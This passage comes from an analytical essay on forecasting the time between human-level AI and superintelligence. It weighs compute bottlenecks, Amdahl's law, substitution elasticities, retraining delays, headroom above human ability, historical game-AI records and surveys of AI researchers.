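The other new method uses the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the forecasters extrapolated that relationship to the revenue they expected at the AC. An advantage of this method is that companies report their revenue, but revenue also depends on things like profit margins and how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

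All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. They acknowledged that they might have chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simplified uplift model before setting his. The agreement also did little to rule out errors elsewhere in the model. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues reported an AI-driven acceleration that had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

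The new anchors have little direct effect on the later steps. They change how much effective compute an AC needs, and therefore when takeoff begins, but not how quickly taste improves or how quickly ideas get harder to find. They could affect the later steps indirectly, since an earlier AC would arrive while companies were still adding chips quickly.

A separate change in the same update did affect the later steps. The model previously assumed that AI benefits from better software immediately. It now simulates the training run needed to turn a new algorithm into a more capable AI. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely, because no matter how quickly AI finds improvements, they can't make it a better researcher until the next model finishes training.

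The update also clarified that the forecasts assume progress as fast as the technology allows, without government intervention or a deliberate slowdown by companies. Some of the forecasters had already been assuming this, but the project's documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays.

Halstead made further adjustments to the time from AC to TED-AI. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months to allow for unknown sequential steps, because the model had until recently left out one such step, the need to retrain models. To represent faster chip production, he also capped each takeoff at two, five or ten years or left it uncapped, with equal chances of each. The caps alone guarantee that about half of his simulated takeoffs reach TED-AI within five years, even if software progress stalls.

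## Would limited computing power stretch the intervals?

People who expect long steps between levels mostly cite limited computing power. A company can copy an AI researcher almost instantly, but every copy needs chips to run, to test its ideas and to train the next model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* names two main obstacles to an explosion on fixed hardware: the company can run only so many experiments at once, and each new generation of AI could take months to train.

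### Amdahl's law

A rule from computer science, Amdahl's law, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 ÷ [u + (1 − u) ÷ s]

Here u is the share of the original time that nothing can shorten, and s is the speed-up of the rest. Suppose AI can't speed up 10% of research. If it does the other 90% ten times as fast, research as a whole goes 5.3 times as fast. If it does the 90% a hundred times as fast, the whole goes 9.2 times as fast. The overall speed-up can't exceed 10 times, however fast AI does the 90%.

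The multipliers in *Takeoff Forecast* are possible only if AI can speed up almost all research work. For research to go 250 times as fast, as Kokotajlo and Lifland expect with a SIAR, the work that AI can't speed up must take less than 0.4% of the original time, or under ten minutes of a 40-hour week. For research to go 2,000 times as fast, as they expect with ASI, that work must take less than about 1.2 minutes of the week.

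Estimates of current progress already show a milder version of the effect. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The gain shrinks because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

One reply is that the share of tasks left to humans keeps shrinking. When it falls from 10% to 5%, the cap on how much research can speed up rises from 10 times to 20 times. The cap is also higher if more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about this substitution, research could go up to about 370 times as fast with humans doing 10% of tasks and unlimited AI labour doing the rest.

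This doesn't help if the slow part is waiting for an experiment to finish. Kokotajlo and Lifland have a better reply for that case, which is that AI can choose better experiments. If each experiment yields five times as much progress, a cap of 10 becomes 50. Raising it to 250 would require each experiment to yield 25 times as much. A SIAR would by definition have 34 times the median researcher's taste, which is more than 25, but nobody has seen such taste in a human or a machine. Choosing better experiments also can't shorten a sequence in which each experiment depends on the result of the last.

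### Can labour replace experiments?

The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. Here, it is the percentage by which companies increase their compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements, and adding labour to a fixed amount of compute eventually stops helping. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

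A standard formula turns the elasticity into a speed of progress:

speed = [½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

C is experiment compute and L is labour, and both are set to 1 today. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes when labour grows and compute doesn't.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
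| 0.71 (complements) | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 (complements) | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 4.6 | 35 | 3,200 | no ceiling |

The first row is close to an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that complements this strong would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

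A ceiling on the speedup from AI lengthens the later steps much more than the first. Kokotajlo and Lifland think humans would need four years to get from SC to SAR, 19 years from SAR to SIAR, and 95 years from SIAR to ASI. With a ceiling of 5.7, the first step would take at least eight months. The second would take at least 3.4 years instead of under four months, and the third would take 17 years instead of two months. With a ceiling of 32, the last two steps would take at least seven months and three years, respectively. Someone could therefore accept a fast start to takeoff and still expect ASI to be a long way off.

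In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research itself. They collected wages, staff numbers, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, so compute and labour looked like good substitutes.

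They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies didn't shift their spending towards staff. This time they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

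The two results conflict because they assume different things about how large experiments must be. Cheap compute lets researchers run more experiments if they can learn what they need from small models, but not if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The regressions can't show which assumption is right, and they use only 27 observations, one per company per year.

The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development compute that year on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. A wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed, both results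 could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong, because they in effect assumed that the number of large experiments never changed. When they calculated compute prices differently, the first result fell to 0.89, on the complements side of the line, though the ceiling at that value would be above 300.

Whitfill and Wu, writing with Cunningham and other colleagues, call these findings inconclusive. They propose that companies give some teams, chosen at random, more staff or more compute, or at least ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice as much of either. Public data may improve, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute.

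### Davidson's replies

Davidson made the fullest case against a low ceiling in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He thinks estimates from factories are weak evidence about AI research. They typically come from periods when the labour-to-capital ratio changed by a factor of about two, whereas a takeoff could change it by a factor of many thousands. Over longer periods the elasticity tends to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms reorganise to make better use of whichever input is plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. The factory estimates also measure only the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter.

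Davidson also argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This would help less if only experiments near the size of the largest models mattered, but he doubts that they are essential. He points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments that large the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If they were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is strong evidence against an elasticity near zero, though it would be weaker if much of the measured progress came from the growth of the training runs themselves.

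Davidson's other main argument is that a low ceiling on the speed-up is implausible. An elasticity of 0.71 implies that trillions of superintelligent researchers, given today's chips, could make software improve only about six times as fast. Davidson has talked to AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, such as stopping failed experiments early and optimising every part of the software, and he doubts that the ceiling is below a factor of 10 or even 30. He therefore thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

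He says this range makes little difference in the early stages of an explosion, but the differences in the table are larger than that suggests. With 100 times the labour, progress is 6 times as fast at one end of his range and 10 times as fast at the other. With 10,000 times the labour, it is 15 times as fast at one end and 100 times as fast at the other.

The ceilings also depend on the assumption that labour and compute have equal weight today. If compute had a weight of a quarter, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.71 would be 32 instead of 5.7. The six researchers guessed how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and their answers fit a weight of about a quarter better than a half. Companies have also spent years adding chips faster than staff. If labour and compute are complements, this would have made labour the scarcer of the two, so extra AI labour would help more at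 first.

Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will at some point rise at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

### Do better algorithms need bigger training runs?

Even if a company could run all the experiments it wanted, the algorithms it found might work well only in training runs larger than it could afford. The main evidence for this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). The current version of their paper estimates that training efficiency rose 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, about half the figure in the comparison of estimates of r above. They attribute 88% of this gain, measured in logarithms, to two changes.

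The larger change was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. To match an LSTM, the Transformer needed about 1/8 of the compute in small training runs and about 1/29 in somewhat larger ones. Extrapolating to about 10²² operations, the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage. The other change was a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data, which adds a further factor of 3.7 at that scale.

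This makes historical progress hard to interpret. If a company adopted Transformers and then discovered nothing new, its advantage over LSTMs would still grow as its training runs grew, and the usual method would count this as rapid progress in algorithms. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of models improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs and not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing to an AI's abilities until training compute grows enough.

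The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out most later developments, including training methods that teach models to reason at length before answering.

More recent evidence points the other way. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, goes further in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, saying that algorithmic progress has been the dominant source of recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders have typically overestimated its training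 compute. If the most advanced models kept improving without enormous growth in training runs, larger runs can't be the main reason for the improvement.

There is also evidence from smaller models. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. The target stayed the same, so researchers can evidently find improvements that don't depend on ever larger models.

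None of this shows how much compute it takes to discover the improvements. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company that keeps its final training runs small has more chips left for experiments. His evidence therefore counts much more against the claim that progress needs bigger training runs than against the claim that it needs more experiments.

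### How long does a new model take to train?

A leading model takes about three months to train. If every step required training a new model from scratch, and training stayed that slow, the three steps from SC to ASI would take at least nine months. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast, the last step takes only two months, less than a single training run.

But training doesn't have to stay that slow. A company can use an efficiency gain either to train a better model in the same time or to train an equally good one faster. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining slows acceleration. In its central case, the quality of software has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training time also has to halve, which takes a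 sixth doubling. Acceleration then takes about 20% longer, but it still happens. In a very aggressive case, where one doubling would otherwise be enough, retraining raises the requirement to two.

The delay is larger if AI takes over research suddenly, before anyone has shortened the training runs. Forethought also built a simple simulation that starts with a 100-day training run and software that doubles in efficiency about every month. It measures the time until AI capabilities become infinite. No real system could reach that point, so only the comparison between the columns is informative.

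| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

If the first training run takes 30 days instead, the explosion lasts about twice as long as it would without retraining, rather than three times as long. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to take less than ten months if training runs still take three months when it begins.

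Retraining is therefore a bigger problem for forecasts of a few months than for forecasts of a few years. A company can also improve an existing model with further training, better tools or more efficient ways of running it, so the time needed for retraining isn't a strict minimum for each step. It is unclear whether such changes could take an AI from one level to the next, particularly for the last step, where the AI has to become far better at every kind of cognitive work.

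### What would more chips add?

The argument so far has held the number of chips fixed, as its purest version does, but in reality that number is growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate from Epoch AI that the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will also slow to 2.5-fold a year.

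Growth in the supply of chips makes little difference to a very short step. In four months, 2.5-fold annual growth adds only 36% more chips. It matters much more over several years, because in the formula above the ceiling on research speed rises in proportion to compute. At that growth rate, a ceiling of 5.7 becomes 14 after one year and 35 after two. The 95 years of human work between SIAR and ASI would then take about three years, instead of 17 under the fixed ceiling. The 19 years of work between SAR and SIAR would take about a year and a half instead of 3.4 years. So even if labour and compute are strong complements, the later steps need not take decades as long as the supply of chips keeps growing.

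AI could also make the supply of computing power grow faster. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes two feedback loops in addition to the one in software. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, it helps produce more of them. Both act more slowly than the software loop.

The step from SAR to SIAR in the AI Futures Model needs about a 40,000-fold increase in effective compute. If software provides a hundredfold gain and then stalls, hardware has to provide the remaining factor of 400. The improvements in the last three rows of the table are invented for illustration.

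| Source of the missing 400-fold increase | Years |
|---|---|
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 6.5 |
| The same, plus an AI-designed chip that is four times as good | 5.0 |
| New factories raise growth to fivefold a year after two years | 4.6 |
| Both the better chip and the new factories | 3.7 |

A single improvement in chips saves a fixed amount of time, however long the step is. Faster growth in computing power saves more time on a longer step, but it depends on factories, power stations and data centres that take years to build. Even with both, a step takes years if software progress stalls, far longer than the few months Kokotajlo and Lifland expect if it doesn't.

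Hardware growth could also slow. So far, AI companies have paid for chips largely with outside investment rather than revenue. Cunningham and colleagues list electricity, capital and the size of the economy as possible limits. They also cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, the 400-fold increase would take almost 15 years.

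## How far above the best humans can AI rise, and in how many fields?

The later steps of a takeoff depend on how much room AI has to improve beyond the best humans, which forecasters call headroom, and on how much skill at AI research carries over to other fields. Even unlimited chips would not produce a SIAR if research ability levelled off just above the best human researcher, and a SIAR that excelled only at AI research would not soon lead to an ASI.

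### Room above the human range

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) argued that AI could rise far above the best humans. He asked how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. The gains could shrink almost at once. If ability rose only with the logarithm of effort, an AI that put in 1,000 units of work would reach an ability of 6.908. Adding that ability to its effort would raise its ability to only 6.915, and the next round would add almost nothing.

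His evidence against this comes from human evolution. If each gain in intelligence took ten times as much selection as the last, *Homo sapiens* should have taken about ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from the earlier *Australopithecus*. The fossil record shows no such slowdown, though he admits the comparison is very simplified. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so most of the difference between the species probably lies in how the brains work. The human brain also uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, our ancestors' brains would have shrunk to save energy as they became more efficient, but they grew.

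The comparison with chimpanzees suggests that modest changes to a brain can have enormous effects. But humans also have language, which lets knowledge build up across people and centuries. Yudkowsky concedes that much of the human lead may come from this accumulated knowledge, and that a species may be able to make such a gain only once. AI systems that learn from human writing already benefit from it. He replies that humans may have barely begun to share knowledge, since AIs could copy skills directly from one to another, which people can't do. But he accepts that the first small amount of sharing may have been worth more than all the improvements still to come.

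The evolutionary evidence also stops at the human level. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do today, and Yudkowsky thinks it plausible that the benefits of extra brainpower have levelled off in recent human evolution. He argues that there is room above humans because our flaws are easy to see. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and programmers write code with brains that evolved for making bows and arrows and outwitting each other. He sees no reason why intelligence should become much harder to improve just past the human level. That is a good reason to expect some headroom, but it doesn't show how long any step would take. He thought the passage to superintelligence might take years, months, days or even seconds.

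Kokotajlo and Lifland think an AI at the limits of intelligence would be at least 1,000 times as good as the best humans at choosing experiments. Their survey put the best researcher's taste in experiments at about three times that of the median researcher at the same company, and they guess that this median researcher is three to ten times as good as the median AI researcher worldwide. Since ability shows no sign of levelling off at the top, they apply a version of Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. A pyramid that has stood for millennia, for example, will probably stand for millennia more. They suggest that the undiscovered part of the range of human ability may similarly be about as large as the part we know.

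This analogy supports only Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess that the best possible human would be about ten times as good as today's best. The remaining factor of 100 has to come from designs that human biology rules out, such as much larger brains or entirely different ways of learning. They compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea and wonders how deep it is miles from the shore.

The steps in their forecast don't need all of that room. A SIAR needs about 10.6 times the best researcher's taste, and raising the progress multiplier from 25 to 2,000 would take an 80-fold improvement in taste if nothing else contributed. If the ceiling were ten times the best human, AI could come very close to the SIAR level, and the multiplier would stay at about 250. At that speed, the 95 years of human work between SIAR and ASI would take four and a half months instead of two. If the ceiling were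 only three times the best human, nobody could build a SIAR. A low ceiling is therefore more likely to put a level out of reach than to delay it slightly, although progress could also slow as AI approached the ceiling, as software progress does in GATE.

### A few large insights or many small ones

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2011 and summarised his position in the Overcoming Bias post *Debating Yudkowsky*. He thought the dispute depended on how many powerful insights into designing a thinking system remain undiscovered. If there were several, a team that found one could build an AI that found the next, and might soon outpace the rest of the world.

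Hanson expected such insights to be rare. He argued that most of the value in most technologies comes from many small innovations, and that intelligence should need more of these than most technologies do because it covers so many tasks. He thought AI had usually advanced when cheaper hardware let people run old methods with more computing power. He also attributed humanity's lead over chimpanzees to culture, which brings little benefit until a species has enough language and enough use for it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he attributes language and cultural evolution to several modest changes in the brain, not to a new kind of brain.

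AI's history since then partly supports both men. The Transformer, the largest source of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured, looks more like one large insight than many small ones. But its advantage increased gradually as training runs grew, and its inventors at Google published the design, so competitors could adopt it.

Many small innovations can still produce fast progress. Hanson did not deny that superintelligence was possible, and according to Yudkowsky he predicted that the world economy would eventually double in size every month to every year. Hanson based his forecasts partly on earlier changes in growth, such as the farming and industrial revolutions. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that we can't predict what comes next from past growth rates without an explanation of what caused them.

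Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a different argument against sudden jumps in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated in writing. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one with almost as large an effect. He therefore predicted that world output would double over some four-year period (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubled within a single year.

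On this view, chimpanzees are a poor guide to AI. Evolution did not select for the ability to do science, and abilities that are not being optimized can change abruptly. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that a system with 95% of the necessary technology may have far less than 10% of the effect. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, added little to existing AI techniques but broke the trend in playing strength. He also argued that because a small number of genetic changes gave humans so many new abilities, some small change to an AI might do the same.

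AI helped programmers for years before it could do the work of a whole research staff, which fits Christiano's picture better. Large jumps are extremely rare in other technologies, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also finds no convincing reason to expect one in AI, though it treats the question as open.

Continuous progress can still be fast. In *Takeoff Forecast*, the progress multiplier rises smoothly from 5 to 2,000 in about a year. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that even Christiano's "slow" takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view. His argument makes it less likely that AI would skip a level, for example because the first superhuman coder was already a superhuman AI researcher, but it doesn't show that the time between levels has to be long.

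### How long did AI take to cross the human range?

Past progress in games and image recognition gives some evidence about how long the later steps might take. The research group AI Impacts (2020) measured how long AI took to cross part or all of the human range in several tasks:

| Task | Part of the range | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | about 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | more than 30 years |
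| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner to high professional | about 20 years |
| Classifying images in the ImageNet test | Untrained to trained human | 3 years |

According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), chess programs took about 11 years to get from superhuman level to the best performance known in 2020, so they must have passed the best humans by about 2009. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), Go programs began crossing the human range some time before 1987, finished in 2017, and took three more years to reach the level of the best program of 2020.

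These findings changed the mind of Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*. In *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, he recalls being convinced that AI would pass very quickly from the level of the least able humans to that of the most able, but he found the record of gradual improvement in chess and Go very persuasive evidence against this. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* notes that the clearest cases of machines crossing the human range in years rather than decades involve easy or narrow problems, such as arithmetic. If general ability is a combination of many narrow skills, each improving at its own pace, it probably won't improve much faster than they do.

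However, most of these figures start from a beginner's level, while the later steps of a takeoff start from the level of the best human. The distance from a typical professional to the best one can be much shorter. After decades of fairly gradual progress in Go, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, five months later.

Chess allows a rough comparison with the step from SAR to SIAR. Human ratings on the Elo scale run from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2,882, and programs gained an average of about 42 points a year while crossing that range. Equal differences in rating mean equal ratios in the odds of winning, so the scale is logarithmic, like the definition of a SIAR. If a typical professional is rated 2,500, the best human is 382 points higher. At 42 points a year, a program would need about 18 years to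 get twice that gap, or 764 points, above the best human.

Those 18 years are very close to the 19 human-only years that Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate for the step from SAR to SIAR. The match is partly luck, since chess programmers had faster computers every year and human-only time excludes extra computing power. But decades of progress in chess do not contradict a forecast of four months, because humans did the research on chess programs, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to make research 64 times as fast on average during this step. Dividing 18 years by 64 gives a little over three months. If AI only doubled the speed of research, the same work would take nine years.

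The records are therefore evidence about how much work a step requires, not about how much AI will speed it up. Even as a guide to the work, they vary widely. The longest crossing took 16 times as long as the shortest, although the shortest also covered a narrower range of ability. The AI Futures Model bases its estimate of how fast research taste improves on such crossings, so the estimate depends on whether taste is more like chess or more like classifying images. Yudkowsky objects generally to forecasts based on comparisons with the past, because people choose different past cases and each thinks their own choice is obvious.

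### Does skill at AI research carry over?

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that getting from SIAR to ASI would take 1.5 jumps, each as large as the step from SAR to SIAR. Only about half a jump was for extending the AI's superiority from AI research to all other cognitive work. They expected skills to carry over especially well if the company trained the AI on tasks designed to teach general skills.

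With their central values, each jump multiplies the total research effort so far by 2.25, and the total is 33.75 years when the SIAR arrives. The human-only time for n jumps is then:

human-only years = 33.75 × (2.25^n − 1)

The table shows the result and the calendar time if the multiplier rises from 250 to 2,000, as they expect. The lowest and highest numbers of jumps are the ends of their 80% interval.

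| Jumps from SIAR to ASI | Human-only time | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 years | 6 days |
| 1.5 | 80 years | 7 weeks |
| 3 | 350 years | 7 months |
| 5 | 1,900 years | 3 years |
| 7.5 | 15,000 years | 25 years |

If skills transfer less than they expect and this step requires three jumps instead of 1.5, it takes more than four times as long. If it requires five, this step alone takes about three times as long as their median for the whole takeoff. They don't measure the half jump, so a forecast of weeks for this step rests largely on a guess about how well skills transfer.

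According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argue that automating AI research would itself take a broad set of abilities, so AI might do most ordinary work before it could do all AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that research takes broad abilities, but they expect companies to automate it early because companies have strong incentives and easy access to the data, and the work is mostly cognitive. They point out that coding has been one of the jobs most open to automation so far.

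If Erdil and Barnett are right, the SAR and a research takeoff would come later, but by then AI would already be good at most other things. The gap between superhuman research and expert ability across the economy (TED-AI) could then be short, or AI could reach TED-AI first.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect research to be narrow enough for AI to master early, yet broad enough for the skills to carry over to almost everything else. These expectations are in tension, but both could be true if the main skill that carries over is building better AI. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) that knew little about law could design a training method that produced an excellent AI lawyer. This would work best in fields with plenty of examples to learn from and a reliable way to tell good work from bad.

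Erdil and Barnett also argue that most of AI's value will come from using it throughout the economy, not from research. Economists generally attribute only about 20% of the growth in labour productivity to research and development, and most of the rest to workers having more equipment and other capital. If productivity grows by 2% a year, that 20% share is 0.4 percentage points. If research contributed ten times as much and nothing else changed, growth would rise to 5.6%, which is fast but not explosive.

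This is a reason to doubt that faster research alone would quickly transform the economy. It has less bearing on the time between levels, because ASI is defined by what an AI can do, not how widely people use it. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that most of the value may eventually lie outside research, but they expect research to produce huge gains in ability in a short time. However, wide use could also improve ability, because an AI that works in hospitals and factories can learn things there that nobody has written down.

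### Experiments, slow feedback and scarce data

The progress multiplier applies only to AI research. Making that research 2,000 times as fast would not make cells grow or concrete set any faster. *Takeoff Forecast* gives a median of two months for the step from SIAR to ASI, so an AI that needed the result of a six-month experiment could not get it in time.

Some fields may not have to wait for new experiments, because an ASI is compared with human experts, who have the same shortage of evidence. An AI that had read every published drug trial might judge new drugs better than any doctor without running another trial. But an ASI has to beat the best expert by a wide margin, and it can't do that, however intelligent it is, if the existing trials don't contain enough information.

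How far AI can surpass the best humans can therefore differ between fields. In noughts and crosses, a careful adult already plays perfectly, so no AI can do better. Other tasks may have a ceiling because the outcome depends largely on chance or on facts that nobody has collected. The argument from the differences between AI researchers provides little evidence about these ceilings. The definition of ASI allows some exceptions because it covers virtually all cognitive tasks, but AI could not meet it if many tasks had low ceilings.

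The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model doesn't treat data separately, and in effect assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland guessed that modeling data separately would delay the forecast dates a little, at least where AI-generated training data is hard to rely on fully. Kokotajlo is generally unimpressed by claims that current methods have reached a limit, but he finds two limitations especially plausible: current AI needs far more examples than people do, and it doesn't keep learning as it works. Both would matter most in fields with little data, but a SIAR could work on them and might remove much of the obstacle.

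Mathematics is a favourable field for AI because a computer can check a formal proof and the work needs no laboratory. Much of software engineering is similar. Tasks such as persuading a client or managing a team are at the other extreme. *Superhuman isn't well specified* notes that an AI able to replace a remote worker would need many soft skills that are hard to teach and measure. Superhuman persuasion is also harder to identify than superhuman chess, because an AI might be more persuasive than people in a study but vary widely in ordinary use.

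AI research is uneven in the same way. The 2026 results for research taste and for very large programs both come from work that is easy to check, so AI could reach the SAR level in the measurable parts of research well before it does in the rest.

An AI can be very good at one task without being good at most others, as predicting protein structures shows. In 2013, Yudkowsky described a scenario in which an AI improved itself until it could predict these structures, then used that ability to build molecular machinery. He wrote in Yudkowsky and Christiano that by 2021, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of determining them. AlphaFold 2 is a specialised program, and no intelligence explosion came before it, so the problem did not need the very powerful general AI it had seemed to need.

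Solving it did not transform the world quickly, either. Yudkowsky noted that people could already design a vaccine in a day, so cutting the design time to an hour would save very little. Most of the delay came afterwards, and he blamed it on bureaucracy. In his 2013 scenario, he had tried to avoid such delays by having the AI order custom proteins from laboratories, some of which could deliver within 72 hours. But an AI that needed many rounds of experiments would still have to wait for each delivery. Ten rounds of 72 hours would take a month, even if the AI needed no time to think between them.

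*AI 2027* also separates superhuman thinking from physical change. Lifland told AXRP that its intelligence explosion happens in 2027 and that an "industrial explosion", in which robots build more robots, follows in 2028. *AI 2027* can place ASI before most of this construction because it defines ASI by cognitive tasks. If AI needed long experience in laboratories, factories or hospitals to match the best human experts in some fields, part of the physical expansion would have to come before ASI, and the last step would take years instead of weeks.

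## What do other forecasters and surveys say about the gap?

Few people outside the AI Futures Project have estimated the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. FutureSearch's forecasters estimated one step, giving a median of one year from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). The largest set of answers comes from AI Impacts, which asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

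### Surveys of AI researchers

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts asked people who had recently published at major AI conferences to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would exist one day. It defined HLMI as machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts then asked how likely machines were to be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of HLMI, and within thirty. A note explained that this meant vastly more capable or vastly cheaper.

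The median estimate of the chance that the gap would last two years or less was 10% in every survey. For a gap of thirty years or less, the median was 50% in 2016 and 60% in both later surveys, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Opinions varied widely. The middle half of the two-year estimates in 2016 ranged from 1% to 25%, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), so about a quarter of the researchers gave such a fast takeoff a chance of 1% or less.

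These figures imply a median gap of thirty years in 2016 and roughly two decades since then. The second estimate is interpolated from a 10% chance by year two and a 60% chance by year thirty, which puts the median between year 17 and year 24, depending on the interpolation method. Lifland's median for the time from AC to ASI is two years.

The definitions make this difference harder to explain, because the researchers start counting from a later milestone. HLMI has to beat people at physical tasks too, such as surgery or wiring a house. TED-AI and ASI concern only cognitive work, so AI could reach both before any machine counted as HLMI. Less progress should remain after HLMI, yet the researchers expect it to take about ten times as long.

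Many respondents probably also overlooked the words "vastly cheaper". If running costs fell by two-thirds each year, about the rate at which Epoch AI thinks models are getting cheaper to develop, machines that were at first only slightly cheaper than human workers would cost a ninth as much two years later. Anyone who counted that as vastly cheaper should have given a much higher figure than 10%.

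AI Impacts also asked how soon HLMI would make overall technological progress dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast. The median researcher gave a 20% chance within two years and an 80% chance within thirty. These medians were the same in all three surveys.

Another question presented the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could cause an intelligence explosion, making technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent thought this argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. In 2022, 33% called it likely or quite likely and 46% unlikely or quite unlikely, compared with 29% and 49% in 2016. A researcher can accept the argument and still expect a long gap, because five years of acceleration need not produce AI that is vastly better than people at every profession.

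### How much thought lies behind the answers?

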